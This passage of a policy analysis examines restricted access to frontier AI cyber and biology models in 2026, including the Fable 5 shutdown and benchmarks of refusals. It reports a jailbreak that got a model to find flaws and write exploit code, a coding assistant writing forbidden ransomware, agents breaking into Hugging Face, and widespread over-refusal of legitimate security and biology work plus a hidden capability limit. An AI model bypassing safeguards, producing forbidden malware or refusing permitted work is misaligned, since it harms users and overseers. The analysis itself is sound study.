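Google's head starts have been much shorter. In July it limited Gemini 3.5 Flash Cyber, a model for finding and patching flaws, to governments and trusted partners at first, as Tolomia reported in *Google is launching three new AI models* (2026). On 30 September it gave Gemini 4 Argon, its most powerful general model, only to vetted defenders through the Fairwind Program. Koray Kavukcuoglu, Google's chief AI architect, wrote that releasing such capabilities safely "requires a phased approach", according to Hürriyet Daily News' *Google restricts access to new AI model over safety concerns*. Google also gave the US government early access.

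Google Cloud's *Gemini Enterprise Agent Platform release notes* (2026) record Argon's general release on 13 October, so defenders had exclusive access for 13 days.

That is too short for most patching. Anthropic reported in May that serious flaws found by Mythos Preview took two weeks to patch on average. The true average is probably longer, since that figure can hardly include the many flaws that are still unpatched. Even at two weeks, a defender who found a flaw with Argon on the first day and reported it immediately could expect the patch around the day of the public release, and users would then still have to install it.

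Google says Argon found a critical vulnerability in software that hospitals use worldwide (Kovacs, *Google Launches Gemini 4 Argon With Guardrail-Free Access for Vetted Defenders*, 2026). The software's maker might produce an emergency patch within 13 days. Every hospital would then have to test and install it, and hospitals can't casually restart the systems they use to treat patients.

A couple of weeks is more useful to an organisation that controls the whole process of fixing its software. A company that runs its own web service can fix a flaw the day after finding it and protect all its users at once. Defenders can also use the time to write rules for detecting new kinds of attack, or to scan their most exposed systems first. Google DeepMind's promise to give Fairwind members an early advantage "before new threats arrive" is reasonable for this kind of work.

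Defenders also got more than a 13-day head start. On the day Google released Argon to everyone, it made a version called Gemini 4 Argon Cyber Permissive generally available, but only to approved Fairwind members. They keep an advantage over the public as long as Google restricts that version and the ordinary version's safeguards keep working. The early release added a short period in which attackers could not try to get around those safeguards. That period may be the best justification for the early release, since defenders' reports from those days could also help Google find weak points before the public launch.

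### What the delay costs

The last premise compares the harm a delay prevents with the harm it causes. While a company restricts a model, defenders outside the programme go without it. In June Anthropic thought that "hundreds of thousands" of organisations, researchers and maintainers would probably need the most advanced cyber tools, but it was then providing them to only about 200 organisations.

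If patching is the bottleneck, restricting Mythos for a few months probably sacrifices little of its value for finding flaws in open-source software. Giving access to another 10,000 bug hunters would mostly produce more reports for maintainers who already can't keep up. It might even make things worse, since those maintainers also receive many poor AI-generated reports.

Restricting access does more harm where the model could help with repairs. A maintainer with a backlog of 50 reports needs help checking which are real, then writing and testing the patches. Keeping that maintainer out of the programme slows down repairs, the step that limits everyone else. A company could strictly restrict exploit writing and still give maintainers this kind of help, either through a product that returns only patches or through its public models. Anthropic has moved in that direction with Claude Security.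 In June it also said it was discussing with other organisations how to substantially expand the reviewing and patching of open-source flaws.

The comparison should also include the attacks that the delay prevented, which nobody can count. If Mythos Preview had been generally released in April, attackers and defenders would have got access at the same time, when over 99% of the flaws it had found were still unpatched, according to Anthropic. Broad access would have brought in more defenders, but an attacker needs only one exploit to use a flaw, whereas defenders have to report it, write a patch and install the patch on every machine. This asymmetry is the best reason to think that a delay of a few months was worthwhile, at least for a model released without strong safeguards. The case is weaker for a model with good safeguards, because attackers gain less from its public release.

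### Marketing and computing power

Some critics doubt that safety was the real reason for the restriction. Describing a model as too dangerous to sell makes it sound impressive, and a list of famous partners adds to that impression. Schneier called Glasswing "a fantastic PR move", and OpenAI's CEO, Sam Altman, called Anthropic's promotion of Mythos "fear-based marketing".

Altman had an obvious interest in saying this, and five months later OpenAI restricted the strongest cybersecurity functions of its own Astra. That doesn't prove him wrong, since OpenAI may also have wanted the publicity. But a restriction can help defenders even if it is good marketing. Mozilla's 271 fixes protect Firefox users regardless of Anthropic's motives.

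A company short of computing power could also present rationing as caution. Restricting a large new model does save computing power, which may have made the decision easier in April, but the need to save it poorly explains what came later. Anthropic released the same class of model to the public in June. A company short of capacity can raise its prices or limit each customer's use, and it gains nothing by checking passports or forbidding a testing firm to work on its clients' networks. The partners also used Mythos Preview heavily, running it over large amounts of code.

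AI companies' motives matter more in judging the evidence for a head start than in judging the policy itself. Most of the figures in favour of a head start come from companies that sell the models, and Schneier complained that Anthropic withholds the details and "just says 'trust us'". Anthropic has good reason to withhold them, because publishing an unpatched flaw would help attackers.

Anthropic's ledger is a partial answer. For each finding, Anthropic publishes a hash, a short code calculated from the full description. The code reveals nothing about the flaw, but changing even one word would produce a different code. When Anthropic later publishes the description, anyone can recalculate the code to check that the description is the original one. By November the ledger had 7,349 entries.

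This stops Anthropic from making up past discoveries or quietly rewriting them. It can't show that a flaw was serious, that nobody else had found it, or that a public model would have missed it. Maintainers can judge severity, and so far they rate far fewer of the flaws as serious than Claude does. Testing whether a public model would have missed the flaws would require Mythos and a public model to search the same code on the same budget, with someone outside Anthropic checking the results.

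## Should governance be in place before release?

The head start argument depends on how well defenders use the extra time. Another argument for restriction is that some applications are so dangerous that the rules for using them, and the means of enforcing those rules, should exist before anyone has access. This argument would hold even if defenders fixed nothing.

Companies already put some governance in place before release. OpenAI has required organisations to apply for access to GPT-Rosalind since its launch, and Anthropic released Fable 5 with classifiers, a data-retention rule and a separate version for vetted users. The dispute is over how much governance must come before release, and for which applications.

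### What "built in" means

Governance of a frontier capability has at least seven parts, and a company loses more by adding some of them late than others.

| Part | What it does | If the company adds it after release |
|---|---|---|
| Identity checks | Tie each account to a person or organisation that can answer for it | Existing users must pass the check or lose access |
| Approved-use rules | Set out what work each user may do | Little is lost, since a company can rewrite its rules in a day |
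| Logs | Keep requests long enough to reveal attacks spread over many of them | Earlier requests are gone for good |
| Separable tiers | Let the company restrict one ability and leave the rest alone | Until then, it can only switch the whole model on or off |
| Revocation | Withdraws access from a user or from everyone | Works on a hosted model, never on downloaded weights |
| Incident reporting | Alerts other companies and the government to misuse and failed safeguards | Nobody else learns from the early incidents |
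| Appeals | Let users challenge a refusal or removal | Users wrongly refused in the meantime have no remedy |

People argue most about the approved-use rules, which are the easiest part of governance to change. Logging and revocation are much harder to add after release, because a company can't recover requests it never logged or take back weights it has published. The case for governance before release is therefore most convincing when it covers logging and revocation and leaves the rules open to revision.

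### The argument in four premises

1. Some uses of the capability could cause severe harm that nobody can undo.
2. Companies or governments can name those uses in advance.
3. The necessary controls are impossible to add later, or much more expensive.
4. Waiting for the controls costs less than the harm one should expect without them.

If an application meets all four conditions, a company should not offer it until the controls are ready. If the first condition is false, a government can wait for the harm to appear and then regulate, as has often happened with pollution. *Social Control of Technological Risks* (Parson, 2016) recalls that millions of dirty cars were on the road before anyone started cleaning them up. Regulation did catch up, but Parson counts this pattern as a success only if nature is resilient enough to survive the delay.

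The fourth premise is a comparison of two quantities:

monthly cost of waiting × months of waiting < reduction in the chance of disaster × cost of the disaster

Suppose a company needs three months to build its controls, and each month of delay costs the public $300 million in lost benefits, or $900 million in total. If the controls are meant to prevent a disaster that would cost $100 billion, waiting is worthwhile as long as they make it at least 0.9 percentage points less likely. For a $5 billion disaster, they would have to make it at least 18 points less likely. These numbers are invented, and for a real model nobody could tell a reduction of 0.9 points from one of 0.1.

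Waiting is much easier to justify if the company holds back less. Suppose the dangerous ability accounts for only a twentieth of the model's benefits, and the company can release the rest immediately. Waiting then costs $45 million, and a reduction of 0.045 points is enough to justify it. A company with separable tiers therefore has reason to be far more cautious about the dangerous part.

### Which applications meet the premises

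| Premise | Work on dangerous pathogens | Writing exploits | Finding and fixing flaws | Ordinary writing help |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Severe, irreversible harm | Yes | Sometimes | Indirectly | Rarely |
| Uses can be named in advance | Mostly | Mostly | Not cleanly | No |
| Controls much harder to add later | Yes | Partly | Partly | No |
| Waiting costs less than the harm | Probably | Probably, for a few months | Probably not | No |

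Pathogen work comes closest to meeting all four. Nobody can undo an epidemic, and vaccines take much longer to develop than software patches. The select agent rules already list dangerous agents and experiments, so companies don't have to invent the category. Late controls are especially weak here, because an attacker may have finished with the model months before doing any harm. The main doubt is how large the risk is, since the best laboratory trial found that mid-2025 models gave novices no significant benefit.

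The argument covers much less than all of biology. When Anthropic launched Fable 5, it diverted almost all biology requests to a weaker model, including many that had nothing to do with weapons. That was tolerable for two months as a crude first version, but the four premises would not justify making it permanent.

In cybersecurity, the argument for governance before release supports early controls on exploit writing, especially against critical infrastructure, but gives little support to withholding help with patches. A company can often restore its systems from backups after an attack, but it can't make stolen medical records secret again, and an attack on a hospital or a power grid can kill people. AI developers can specify which kinds of attack work they mean to restrict, as Anthropic has done with its tiers. The ability to find flaws is harder to restrict separately because it comes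 with ordinary coding ability, and maintainers need help with repairs now.

Ordinary writing help meets almost none of the criteria for requiring governance before release. Controls can be added after release, as when OpenAI stopped reviewing GPT-3 applications and later required approval again for a few sensitive uses. The best counterexample is election interference, which is hard to undo because countries seldom rerun an election. But honest campaign staff also write persuasive messages, and no list of forbidden writing tasks would separate their work from a covert operation.

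### The Collingridge dilemma

In 1980, the British scholar David Collingridge described the main difficulty with early regulation. Early in a technology's life, people can control it but don't know enough about its harms to justify doing so. Later they know more, but "by the time these consequences are apparent, control has become costly and slow" (quoted in Genus and Stirling, 2018, *Collingridge and the dilemma of control*). The early lack of knowledge undermines the second premise, and the later difficulty of control supports the third.

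Parson makes a good reply to the first half by pointing out that a new technology may carry a familiar risk. Regulators didn't need to understand every new factory process to predict what its smoke would do. Similarly, models that write exploits are new, but security professionals already know a great deal about the damage exploits cause.

Parson also identifies cases where this reply fails, including artificial intelligence. Some technologies are so loosely defined that a single name covers many different activities, so rules written for that name cover too much or too little. A rule on writing working exploits against other people's systems would have much less of this problem than a rule on "frontier AI".

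An essay on anticipatory ethics from the Knight First Amendment Institute raises a related objection: people can't reliably predict a technology's effects on the world from its internal properties, because much depends on the systems it becomes part of and how people repurpose it. OpenAI, for example, guessed wrong about how people would misuse GPT-3. Direct tests of models weaken the objection, because they measure an ability instead of forecasting it. But a test on a cyber range doesn't show how many criminals will use the ability or how fast defenders will respond, so the expected harm in the fourth premise remains largely a guess.

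Collingridge proposed remedies for his dilemma, though Genus and Stirling complain that scholars cite the dilemma far more than they engage with the remedies. Collingridge recommended keeping several options open and preferring decisions with a low "control cost", meaning the cost of correcting a mistake. He also favoured technologies in which people discover mistakes quickly and lose little from them.

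A hosted model with separate tiers does well by these standards, because the developer can loosen or tighten a restriction within days. Publishing the weights does very badly. Parson similarly argues that regulators who impose controls under deep uncertainty must be able to tighten, loosen or redesign them as knowledge improves.

### Learning from use

OpenAI objects that a company can't design good safeguards without watching people use its models. Its approach, which it calls iterative deployment, is to release a series of gradually stronger systems and learn from each. OpenAI's *How we think about safety and alignment* explains that the company once expected artificial general intelligence (AI that can do most mental work as well as people can) to arrive in a sudden leap. That belief justified its unusual caution with GPT-2. OpenAI now expects continuous progress, in which "deployment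 aids rather than opposes safety".

If this is right, a company that waits also gives up information that would have made its next model safer, and the fourth premise leaves out this loss.

Miles Brundage, OpenAI's former head of policy research, accused the company of rewriting the history of GPT-2. According to Fortune (2025), he thought the company's post biased it towards releasing models unless there was incontrovertible evidence of immediate danger. That standard works badly for rare disasters, because the only incontrovertible evidence may be the disaster itself. Iterative deployment works well when mistakes are frequent, visible and small enough to survive, which is true of spam but not of an engineered epidemic.

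OpenAI accepts part of this. The same post says some models may be so risky that the company would release them only to trusted users or in constrained settings. OpenAI later described its limited preview of GPT-5.5-Cyber as part of an iterative process, combined with stronger verification, misuse monitoring and limits on approved uses. A company can therefore learn from use while still restricting access, by admitting users in stages.

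What a company learns from a limited release depends on whom it admits. Vetted defenders soon notice when a classifier blocks legitimate work, but they reveal much less about how criminals would behave because they have no need to evade the safeguards. Hired testers can fill some of this gap, but the company will probably discover other methods of attack only after a public release. That is a reason to have logs and a way to revoke access ready on the first day, because they determine how much the company can learn from an attack and how quickly it can respond.

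### Permissionless innovation

Advocates of permissionless innovation think people should be free to try new technologies by default, and that regulators should step in when they can show a serious harm. The policy analyst Adam Thierer popularised the phrase in a 2014 book of that name. Advocates object mostly to the fourth premise, because they believe rules written in advance protect established companies and prevent benefits nobody has thought of yet.

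It is reasonable to worry that requiring governance before release would favour established companies, since Anthropic and OpenAI can pay for reviewers, lawyers and round-the-clock monitoring more easily than a new competitor can. RUSI's *Gatekeeping the Frontier* adds that giving the US government early access to a model can also protect a company from competition and help it win contracts. One answer is to apply the rules only to models that test above a set level of capability, because a developer that can afford to train such a model can probably afford to vet its users. This doesn't help small university groups that build specialised biology tools, which may be unable to afford a review system.

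The effect on unforeseen benefits depends on how the company writes its rules. Fable 5's classifiers block certain kinds of request and allow everything else, so a use that nobody predicted goes through unless it resembles a dangerous one. An approved-use list forbids an unpredicted use until somebody adds it. Advocates of permissionless innovation are right that such a list would be a terrible way to govern a general-purpose model. It is easier to defend for a narrow ability such as attacking industrial control systems, where an unexpected use is at least as likely to be an attack as a benefit. Even there, users need a way to propose uses the company hasn't listed, as applicants for Microsoft's face recognition can.

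### The shutdown of Fable 5 and Mythos 5

Anthropic's experience in June 2026 showed that things can go badly when a developer has prepared safeguards but nobody has agreed what to do if one fails.

Anthropic released Fable 5 to the public on 9 June and Mythos 5 to a small group of approved partners. In the month before the launch, the company had doubled the number of researchers and engineers working on safeguards. The US government, the UK's AI Security Institute and private testers had helped to attack those safeguards for thousands of hours. An executive order of 2 June had provided for voluntary government testing before release, but officials were still working out how it would operate.

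Researchers at Amazon then reported a way to bypass Fable's safeguards. Their prompts got the model to identify several software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit the flaw.

On 12 June 2026, Anthropic received an export-control directive to suspend access to both models for all foreign nationals, inside or outside the United States, including its own employees. Anthropic complained in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) that the letter gave no details of the security concern and that officials had offered only verbal evidence of a narrow jailbreak. Because Anthropic had "no reliable way to verify nationality in real-time" (*Redeploying Fable 5*, 2026), it disabled both models for everybody. Its other models stayed available.

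The administration maintained that Anthropic had failed to respond seriously when Amazon raised the problem, according to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026). An official had also told Axios that the government tried and failed to persuade Anthropic to pause the release. The official wanted the model locked down until the government had hardened its national security systems.

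The government did not publish the order or its legal basis. According to Lawfare, the order most likely relied on the deemed-export rule, which treats giving controlled technology to a foreigner in the United States as an export to that person's home country. The Commerce Department can impose such a restriction by letter, with immediate effect and no public consultation. It has regularly sent similar letters to companies that sell chips and chipmaking equipment to China, according to Just Security. An essay on the Harvard Law Review blog questioned whether the rule fitted this case, because the letter covered the models themselves and not particular answers users receive. Jeffrey Kessler, the under-secretary responsible for export controls, later told Congress that the decision had not gone through interagency review and had not needed to, S&P Global (2026) reported.

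Access came back in stages. On 26 June, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick allowed Anthropic to restore Mythos 5 to a list of American organisations and their foreign employees, but reserved the right to change the list "at any time". *US allows partial release of Anthropic's Mythos AI model* (Fatimah, 2026) put the number at more than 100 companies and institutions. The government lifted the controls on both models on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned the next day, 19 days after Anthropic switched it off.

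Mythos, the model with fewer safeguards, came back first, probably because it went to a small number of known organisations. Officials could approve these by name, which they couldn't do for the general public. Vetting didn't prevent the shutdown of Mythos, but it probably shortened it.

### How serious the jailbreak was

When Anthropic tested other models on the vulnerabilities in Amazon's report, several less capable ones, including GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, could find them too. Every model it tried, even Claude Haiku 4.5, one of Anthropic's smallest, could write the same exploit demonstration. Anthropic had an interest in this result, but at least one outsider agreed. Alex Stamos, a former security chief at Facebook, reviewed an analysis of Amazon's research and said that "pretty much nobody" in cybersecurity saw a factual basis for the government's action, according to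 AsiaOne's *OpenAI and Anthropic limit new AI models to Trump-approved customers* (2026).

Companies and governments had no common way to judge the severity of a jailbreak. Anthropic has since proposed one, with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others helping to draft it. It scores a jailbreak on four criteria:

- how far it takes an attacker beyond what existing tools can do
- how many different kinds of attack it helps with
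- how little effort an attacker needs to turn it into a real attack
- how easily other people could find it

If Anthropic's tests are right, Amazon's technique would score low on the first criterion. It would apparently score low on the second too, but it might score higher on the third because, by Anthropic's own description, it amounted to asking the model to read some code and fix the flaws. A scale like this would not have settled the disagreement in June, but it would have given both sides specific criteria to argue about.

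Anthropic also trained a new classifier that blocks the technique in over 99% of cases, but it flags more harmless coding and debugging requests than the old one did. If the technique gave attackers nothing new, ordinary programmers got a worse product in exchange for very little added security.

### Would identity checks have prevented it?

Anthropic's explanation suggests that better identity checks would have helped. If the company had known every user's nationality, it could have cut off foreign users and let Americans keep their access.

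A login check would not have been enough. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* points out that people also reach models through API calls, tools built into other companies' software, and autonomous agents. An American bank with a verified account might still break the order if a Canadian employee used an internal program that called Fable 5. To comply while keeping Americans connected, Anthropic would have needed its customers to provide nationality records for their staff and, in some cases, for their own customers.

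Even a perfect system for checking nationality would have saved only part of the service. Foreign hospitals, banks and security teams would still have lost access, and so would Anthropic's foreign engineers, some of whom might have been needed to fix the problem. Nationality is also a poor test of risk. A jailbreak works regardless of the user's nationality, so an American criminal who kept access could still have used one, while a security worker at a British power company would have been cut off.

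Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* argues that the government wanted to block Fable for everyone and used export controls because they were available, knowing that Anthropic could comply only by switching the model off. The official's remarks about seeking a pause fit this explanation. If the explanation is correct, identity checks would have defeated the order's purpose, and the government might have looked for another way to block the model for everyone.

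The best defence of the order is that officials had to act before they could be sure. Centre Law Group's *Two Export-Control Readings of the Fable 5 Suspension* describes it as conservative to suspend access quickly and broadly if a jailbreak might expose dangerous capabilities, and to assess the technical merits later. This defence is reasonable up to a point, because a government can reverse a suspension but not a successful attack. But the suspension prevented harm only if Fable gave attackers something they couldn't get elsewhere, and officials could have checked that in days by trying other models. They also took Mythos 5 away from defenders, although Amazon's report concerned Fable.

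The fault therefore lay mainly in the order, which was broader than the problem and came without published reasons or a stated way to get it lifted. Anthropic also bears some responsibility if it dismissed Amazon's warning. The company had said it wanted the government to be able to block unsafe releases under a clear statutory process, but no such process existed when it launched the model.

The episode also supports Collingridge's point about late control. Fable 5 had been public for only three days, but withdrawing it still disrupted customers around the world. Some companies had set their software to adopt the newest model automatically. By contrast, when OpenAI limited the release of GPT-5.6 Sol on 26 June to about 20 government-approved customers, at the administration's request, nobody lost a tool they already relied on. OpenAI did object to this kind of process as a long-term default.

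### Rules that only use could correct

The access programmes provide the strongest evidence for iterative deployment. OpenAI and Anthropic each redrew their cybersecurity tiers after about six months of operation, having learned more about which permissions different security teams needed. They probably could not have drawn the tiers correctly at the start.

Anthropic's 30-day data-retention rule for Mythos-class models is a more complicated example. It was meant to catch attacks, including those by people using a business customer's stolen credentials. Consumers noticed no difference because Anthropic already kept their data. The rule affected organisations with zero-data-retention agreements, under which Anthropic stores nothing after answering a request.

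A safeguard meant to stop attackers made the new models difficult for many of these organisations to use, especially in regulated industries, and kept out banks and law firms. Some organisations handle privileged legal documents or drug-safety reports, which only certain people may see. Others would have had to notify all their customers and amend contracts before a new supplier could hold their data.

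After consulting more than 100 customers, Anthropic announced a replacement at the start of September, described in *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers*. Customers can keep the monitoring data in their own cloud accounts, under their own encryption keys. Anthropic's automated systems still scan a rolling window of traffic for signs of serious misuse, but send any warnings to the customer, whose staff investigate, so no Anthropic employee has to read the data.

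Willing (2026), in *Anthropic Drops Data Retention Requirement for Mythos and Fable 5.1*, attributed the change to pushback from business customers. But as The Stack reported, customers must still store data that Anthropic's systems can monitor, and in November the default retention period for everyone else was still 30 days.

The new arrangement solves the confidentiality problem but somewhat weakens oversight. It should work well against an outsider with a stolen password, because the customer wants to catch that person as much as Anthropic does. It is less effective if the people who receive the warnings are the ones misusing the model.

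Anthropic is introducing the system in phases. Until it is ready, eligible customers can use Fable models for internal work with no retention, according to Anthropic's *Covered Models*. The real-time classifiers still apply to these customers, and Anthropic can withdraw the exemption. But for them, Anthropic has temporarily given up the method it considered necessary for catching the most sophisticated attacks.

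Anthropic could have avoided some of this. It needed its customers' help to design the replacement, but it could have learned about the conflict before the launch by asking a few banks and law firms, which had strict confidentiality duties long before June.

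## Who is kept out, and what it costs them

Banks and law firms got Anthropic to replace a data-retention rule that kept them from using its strongest models, but a volunteer who maintains a free software library or a biologist at a six-person start-up has no account manager to complain to.

People who favour broad availability think there are many users like these. Much of the software everyone relies on comes from people with no security department, and many skilled researchers work for themselves or live in countries without a frontier AI company. Any scheme that checks employers and certificates will miss some of them. Supporters of broad availability also argue that public use exposes faults that private testing misses, and that restricted access helps companies that are already ahead.

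In *The safety penalty*, Cisco's threat research group, Cisco Talos, uses the title phrase for the time security teams lose when safeguards designed for the general public block their work. Attackers avoid this delay because they can download an open-weight model such as GLM-5.2 and remove its safety training if they need to. After OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July, Hugging Face's usual cloud model refused to help investigate. Its staff switched to GLM-5.2, but the switch delayed their response. Cisco Talos says most organisations lack the expertise to switch at short notice.

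The argument is partly inconsistent. If open-weight models have nearly caught up, as Cisco Talos believes, restricting frontier models does little to stop attackers, but it also harms defenders less, because they can run the open-weight models too. If frontier models are still far ahead, losing access to them sets back both defenders and attackers a lot. In both cases, defenders still have to pay for hardware and expertise and face delays in the middle of an emergency, which small teams are least able to handle.

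Fable 5 offers some evidence that open testing finds faults. Anthropic's bounty hunters had found no universal jailbreak in over 1,000 hours, yet CyberScoop reported that Amazon and another researcher claimed to have jailbroken the model within days of its public release. Amazon's finding was much narrower than a universal jailbreak. Amazon was also among the first companies to get Mythos Preview (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic is giving companies, including Amazon, Apple, and Microsoft, access*), so it might well have tested Fable under a restricted release too, which makes the second researcher the better example for supporters of open testing.

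### Fewer than 5% of sessions

Anthropic's main figure on blocked work, based on early data, is that Fable 5's safeguards triggered in fewer than 5% of sessions. The company did not break this down by occupation when it announced the model.

An average like this can be low even if the safeguards interrupt some groups in every session. Suppose that security professionals and biologists account for 3% of sessions, that all of their sessions trigger a fallback, and that 1% of everyone else's do. The overall rate would be just under 4%. These numbers are invented, but they are consistent with Anthropic's figure.

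Counting sessions also treats one fallback in a day's work the same as 50. It leaves out people who have learned not to ask. The figure is now out of date, since Anthropic has cut biology fallbacks by about 85% and released two newer versions of Fable. It is good evidence that most customers rarely noticed the safeguards in June, but we can learn almost nothing from it about the people most likely to need what the safeguards block.

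Cybersecurity researchers complained at once. Franceschi-Bicchierai (2026), in *Cybersecurity researchers aren't happy about the guardrails on Anthropic's Fable*, quoted Valentina Palmiotti, a security researcher at IBM X-Force, who said that Fable rejected anything "tangentially cyber related", even reading a blog post. A Ukrainian version of the story, *Дослідники з кібербезпеки незадоволені обмеженнями у Fable від Anthropic* (Сизов, 2026), also quoted Matt Suiche, a veteran of the field, who said that asking for secure code was enough to get a user downgraded to the weaker model. Suiche suspected that the safeguards reacted to keywords, but he also called the restrictions understandable.

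Helton (2026), in *I'm Sorry Dave, This Request Triggered Restrictions On Violative Cyber Content*, describes asking Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, a harmless question about new settings for git hooks, small scripts that run automatically when programmers save or share their work. Claude Code refused on cybersecurity grounds. Helton applied to the Cyber Verification Program and was approved a few days later. Claude Code then wrote ransomware for him, which the programme forbids. This happened in April, under the old single-level programme, and one researcher's experience can't establish how often either error happens.

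All these users at least knew that a safeguard had stopped them. Fortune (2026) reported that Fable 5 also launched with a hidden limit on its use for AI research, which Anthropic withdrew after a backlash from researchers and developers. A hidden limit is worse for honest users than a refusal, because they may mistake a deliberately weakened answer for the best the model can do and so have no reason to apply for an exemption.

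### Refusals in a security competition

Complaints come from people who choose to complain, so tests with a fixed set of requests are more useful. *Defensive Refusal Bias* (Campbell, Kale and colleagues, 2026) tested models on 2,390 prompts from the National Collegiate Cyber Defense Competition, in which student teams protect live systems from professional attackers. Every prompt was therefore legitimate, but the models refused 12.2% of them, counting vague or watered-down answers as refusals.

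The rate varied greatly with the task:

- 43.8% for hardening a system, which means closing off ways to attack it
- 34.3% for analysing malware
- 22.7% for assessing vulnerabilities
- 18.9% for responding to an incident
- none for analysing logs

The models refused 21.8% of prompts in which students said they had permission, compared with 11.6% of the others. When the researchers removed the mention of permission but kept the task, refusals of those prompts fell to 13.7%. The models may have learned that people attempting a jailbreak often claim to be security researchers.

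A model shouldn't lift a safeguard because of a claim anyone can type, but refusing more often because of that claim penalises honest people for explaining themselves. This result supports trusted access programmes, which check a user's permission and record it on the account, so the user doesn't have to justify the request in the prompt.

The evidence only partly supports Suiche's suspicion about keywords. Prompts containing words such as "exploit" or "payload" were refused 2.72 times as often as others. But Campbell and colleagues could predict refusals far better from a measure of each prompt's overall meaning than from those words and claims of authorisation combined. Avoiding a few alarming words would therefore not reliably prevent refusals.

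The main weakness is that the researchers tested models from 2024 (Claude 3.5 Sonnet, GPT-4o and Llama 3.3), so their numbers don't describe the models or classifiers of late 2026. They also left out professionals, open-source maintainers and long agent tasks.

### Refusals in biology

*RefusalBench* (Weidener, Brkić and colleagues, 2026) tested 19 models on protein design in May 2026. It used 47 sets of three requests. Within each set, the task stayed the same and only the target changed, from an ordinary human protein to one from a more dangerous organism, and then to a toxin or a protein from the most tightly controlled pathogens. One harmless request asks for a protein that binds to EGFR, a human protein that several cancer drugs target. Each model got every request five times. The test also included 15 openly harmful requests that any careful model should refuse.

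| Share of requests refused | Human proteins | Most dangerous targets, legitimate research | Openly harmful requests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K2.6 | 91.5% | 95.3% | 100% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 76.6% | 100% | 100% |
| GPT-5.5 | 57.9% | 87.7% | 100% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 33.3% | 100% | 100% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 3.8% | 17.0% | 96.0% |
| Grok 4.20 | 3.0% | 81.7% | 100% |
| Mistral Large 3 | 0.4% | 0.9% | 1.3% |

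Anthropic's models refused 10.1% of requests to predict the structure of harmless human proteins and 83.6% of requests to design enzymes from them. Refusals on human proteins more than doubled between Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7. Opus 4.6 already refused every request about the most dangerous targets, so the added strictness blocked no more of those.

Grok's results suggest that a model can refuse openly harmful requests without refusing much harmless work. But none of the harmful requests in this test were disguised, so a developer worried about determined attackers might need a broader filter than one that would score well on this test. The test also covers only protein design, and the researchers generated its wording from templates, so it leaves out most of biology and the way scientists phrase their own requests.

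Another test, *BioSecBench-Refusal* (Wintermute, Bhasin and colleagues, 2026), gave AI agents 61 routine tasks adapted from published research and 46 invented tasks with a hidden danger. One routine task asked for molecules that bind to a cobra toxin, as in work on antivenom. One dangerous task asked how to produce the protein in an attached file, and that protein was a toxin.

The researchers tried 16 combinations of a model and the software that runs it. Refusal rates ranged from 7% to 74% on routine tasks and from 1% to 62% on tasks with hidden dangers. Nearly every combination refused the routine tasks more often. Most refusals came from the provider's filter before the model had examined the files. With GPT-5.5, for example, the filter blocked 40% of routine tasks and the model refused another 4%.

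So the filters blocked a good deal of honest work and still missed much of the dangerous work they were meant to catch. The comparison is a little unfair to the filters, because the researchers wrote the dangerous tasks to avoid obvious warning signs and chose routine tasks that often contained such signs. Wintermute and colleagues also say that their routine tasks are not perfectly safe, and that a public chatbot may reasonably refuse more than a service for verified scientists. Because the tasks come from published papers, the test leaves out early or commercial work, which is most of what a small biotechnology firm does.

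*BioTIER* (2026) gives a more favourable picture. Most of the 52 models it tested answered the large majority of harmless biology questions, and it concludes that stricter refusals on dangerous topics need not lead to refusals in the rest of biology. The findings probably differ because refusals concentrate in specialised work such as protein design, which is a small part of biology overall but nearly all of some people's jobs.

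RefusalBench and BioSecBench-Refusal both tested models older than Fable 5. Neither compared approved users with everyone else, so they measure the problem that trusted access is meant to solve, but not how well trusted access solves it.

### The current rules, group by group

By December 2026 most of the groups that critics worry about can get something, but seldom everything.

| Group | What they can apply for | What remains closed or harder to get |
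|---|---|---|
| Independent security researchers | Anthropic's Defense Access, OpenAI's Daybreak Blue | Tiers for writing exploits and testing by attack |
| Open-source maintainers | The same two tiers | The same higher tiers |
| Users of third-party coding tools | Anthropic's two lower tiers, if the tool takes part | Specialized Access, or all tiers if the tool doesn't take part |
| Small biotechnology firms | GPT-Rosalind, Mythos for life sciences | Free seats for academic laboratories |
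| Laboratories outside the United States | GPT-Rosalind and Mythos, as organisations | OpenAI's plan for individual university laboratories |
| Governments without a frontier developer | Anthropic's tiers, Google's Fairwind Program | Specialized Access without a US government review |

Open-source maintainers have gained the most since April, because Defense Access covers confirming and ranking flaws, which takes up much of their time. Independent researchers who find flaws for a living lose more, because companies often need to see a working exploit before they believe a bug report.

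Users of third-party tools can enrol in Anthropic's programme only if their platform supports it and sends them a link, which the platform has no duty to do. In *Anthropic Cybersecurity Verification Program*, a thread on the forum of the coding tool Cursor, one customer was told that the option existed for Enterprise teams but not for individual plans. That customer could apply to Anthropic directly and work in Anthropic's own software, but this would mean paying for a second subscription and changing tools.

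Even direct customers may have to apply twice, because Anthropic treats a Claude account and a developer account as separate organisations, and approval for one doesn't carry over to the other. A freelancer who uses both therefore needs two approvals, while a single approval can cover hundreds of analysts at a large company.

In biology, a start-up can apply for GPT-Rosalind but has a shorter track record. OpenAI has accepted organisations from outside the United States since September. However, a laboratory in Munich can't apply by itself, as one in Boston can, so it presumably has to wait for its university to act.

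By June, Anthropic had extended Mythos to more than 200 companies and governments, and its rules now include a list of evidence for government red teams. But a foreign government that wanted Specialized Access to test its own power grid would have to involve US officials in the decision. The June shutdown, which began as an order against foreign nationals, showed how suddenly such access can end.

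### Whether price comes back

The price of the restricted models fell sharply during the year.

| Month in 2026 | Model | Price per million input tokens | Price per million output tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| April | Mythos Preview | More than $20 | More than $100 |
| June | Mythos 5 | $10 | $50 |
| September | Mythos 5.1 | $10 | $50 |
| November | Mythos 5.2 | $8 | $40 |

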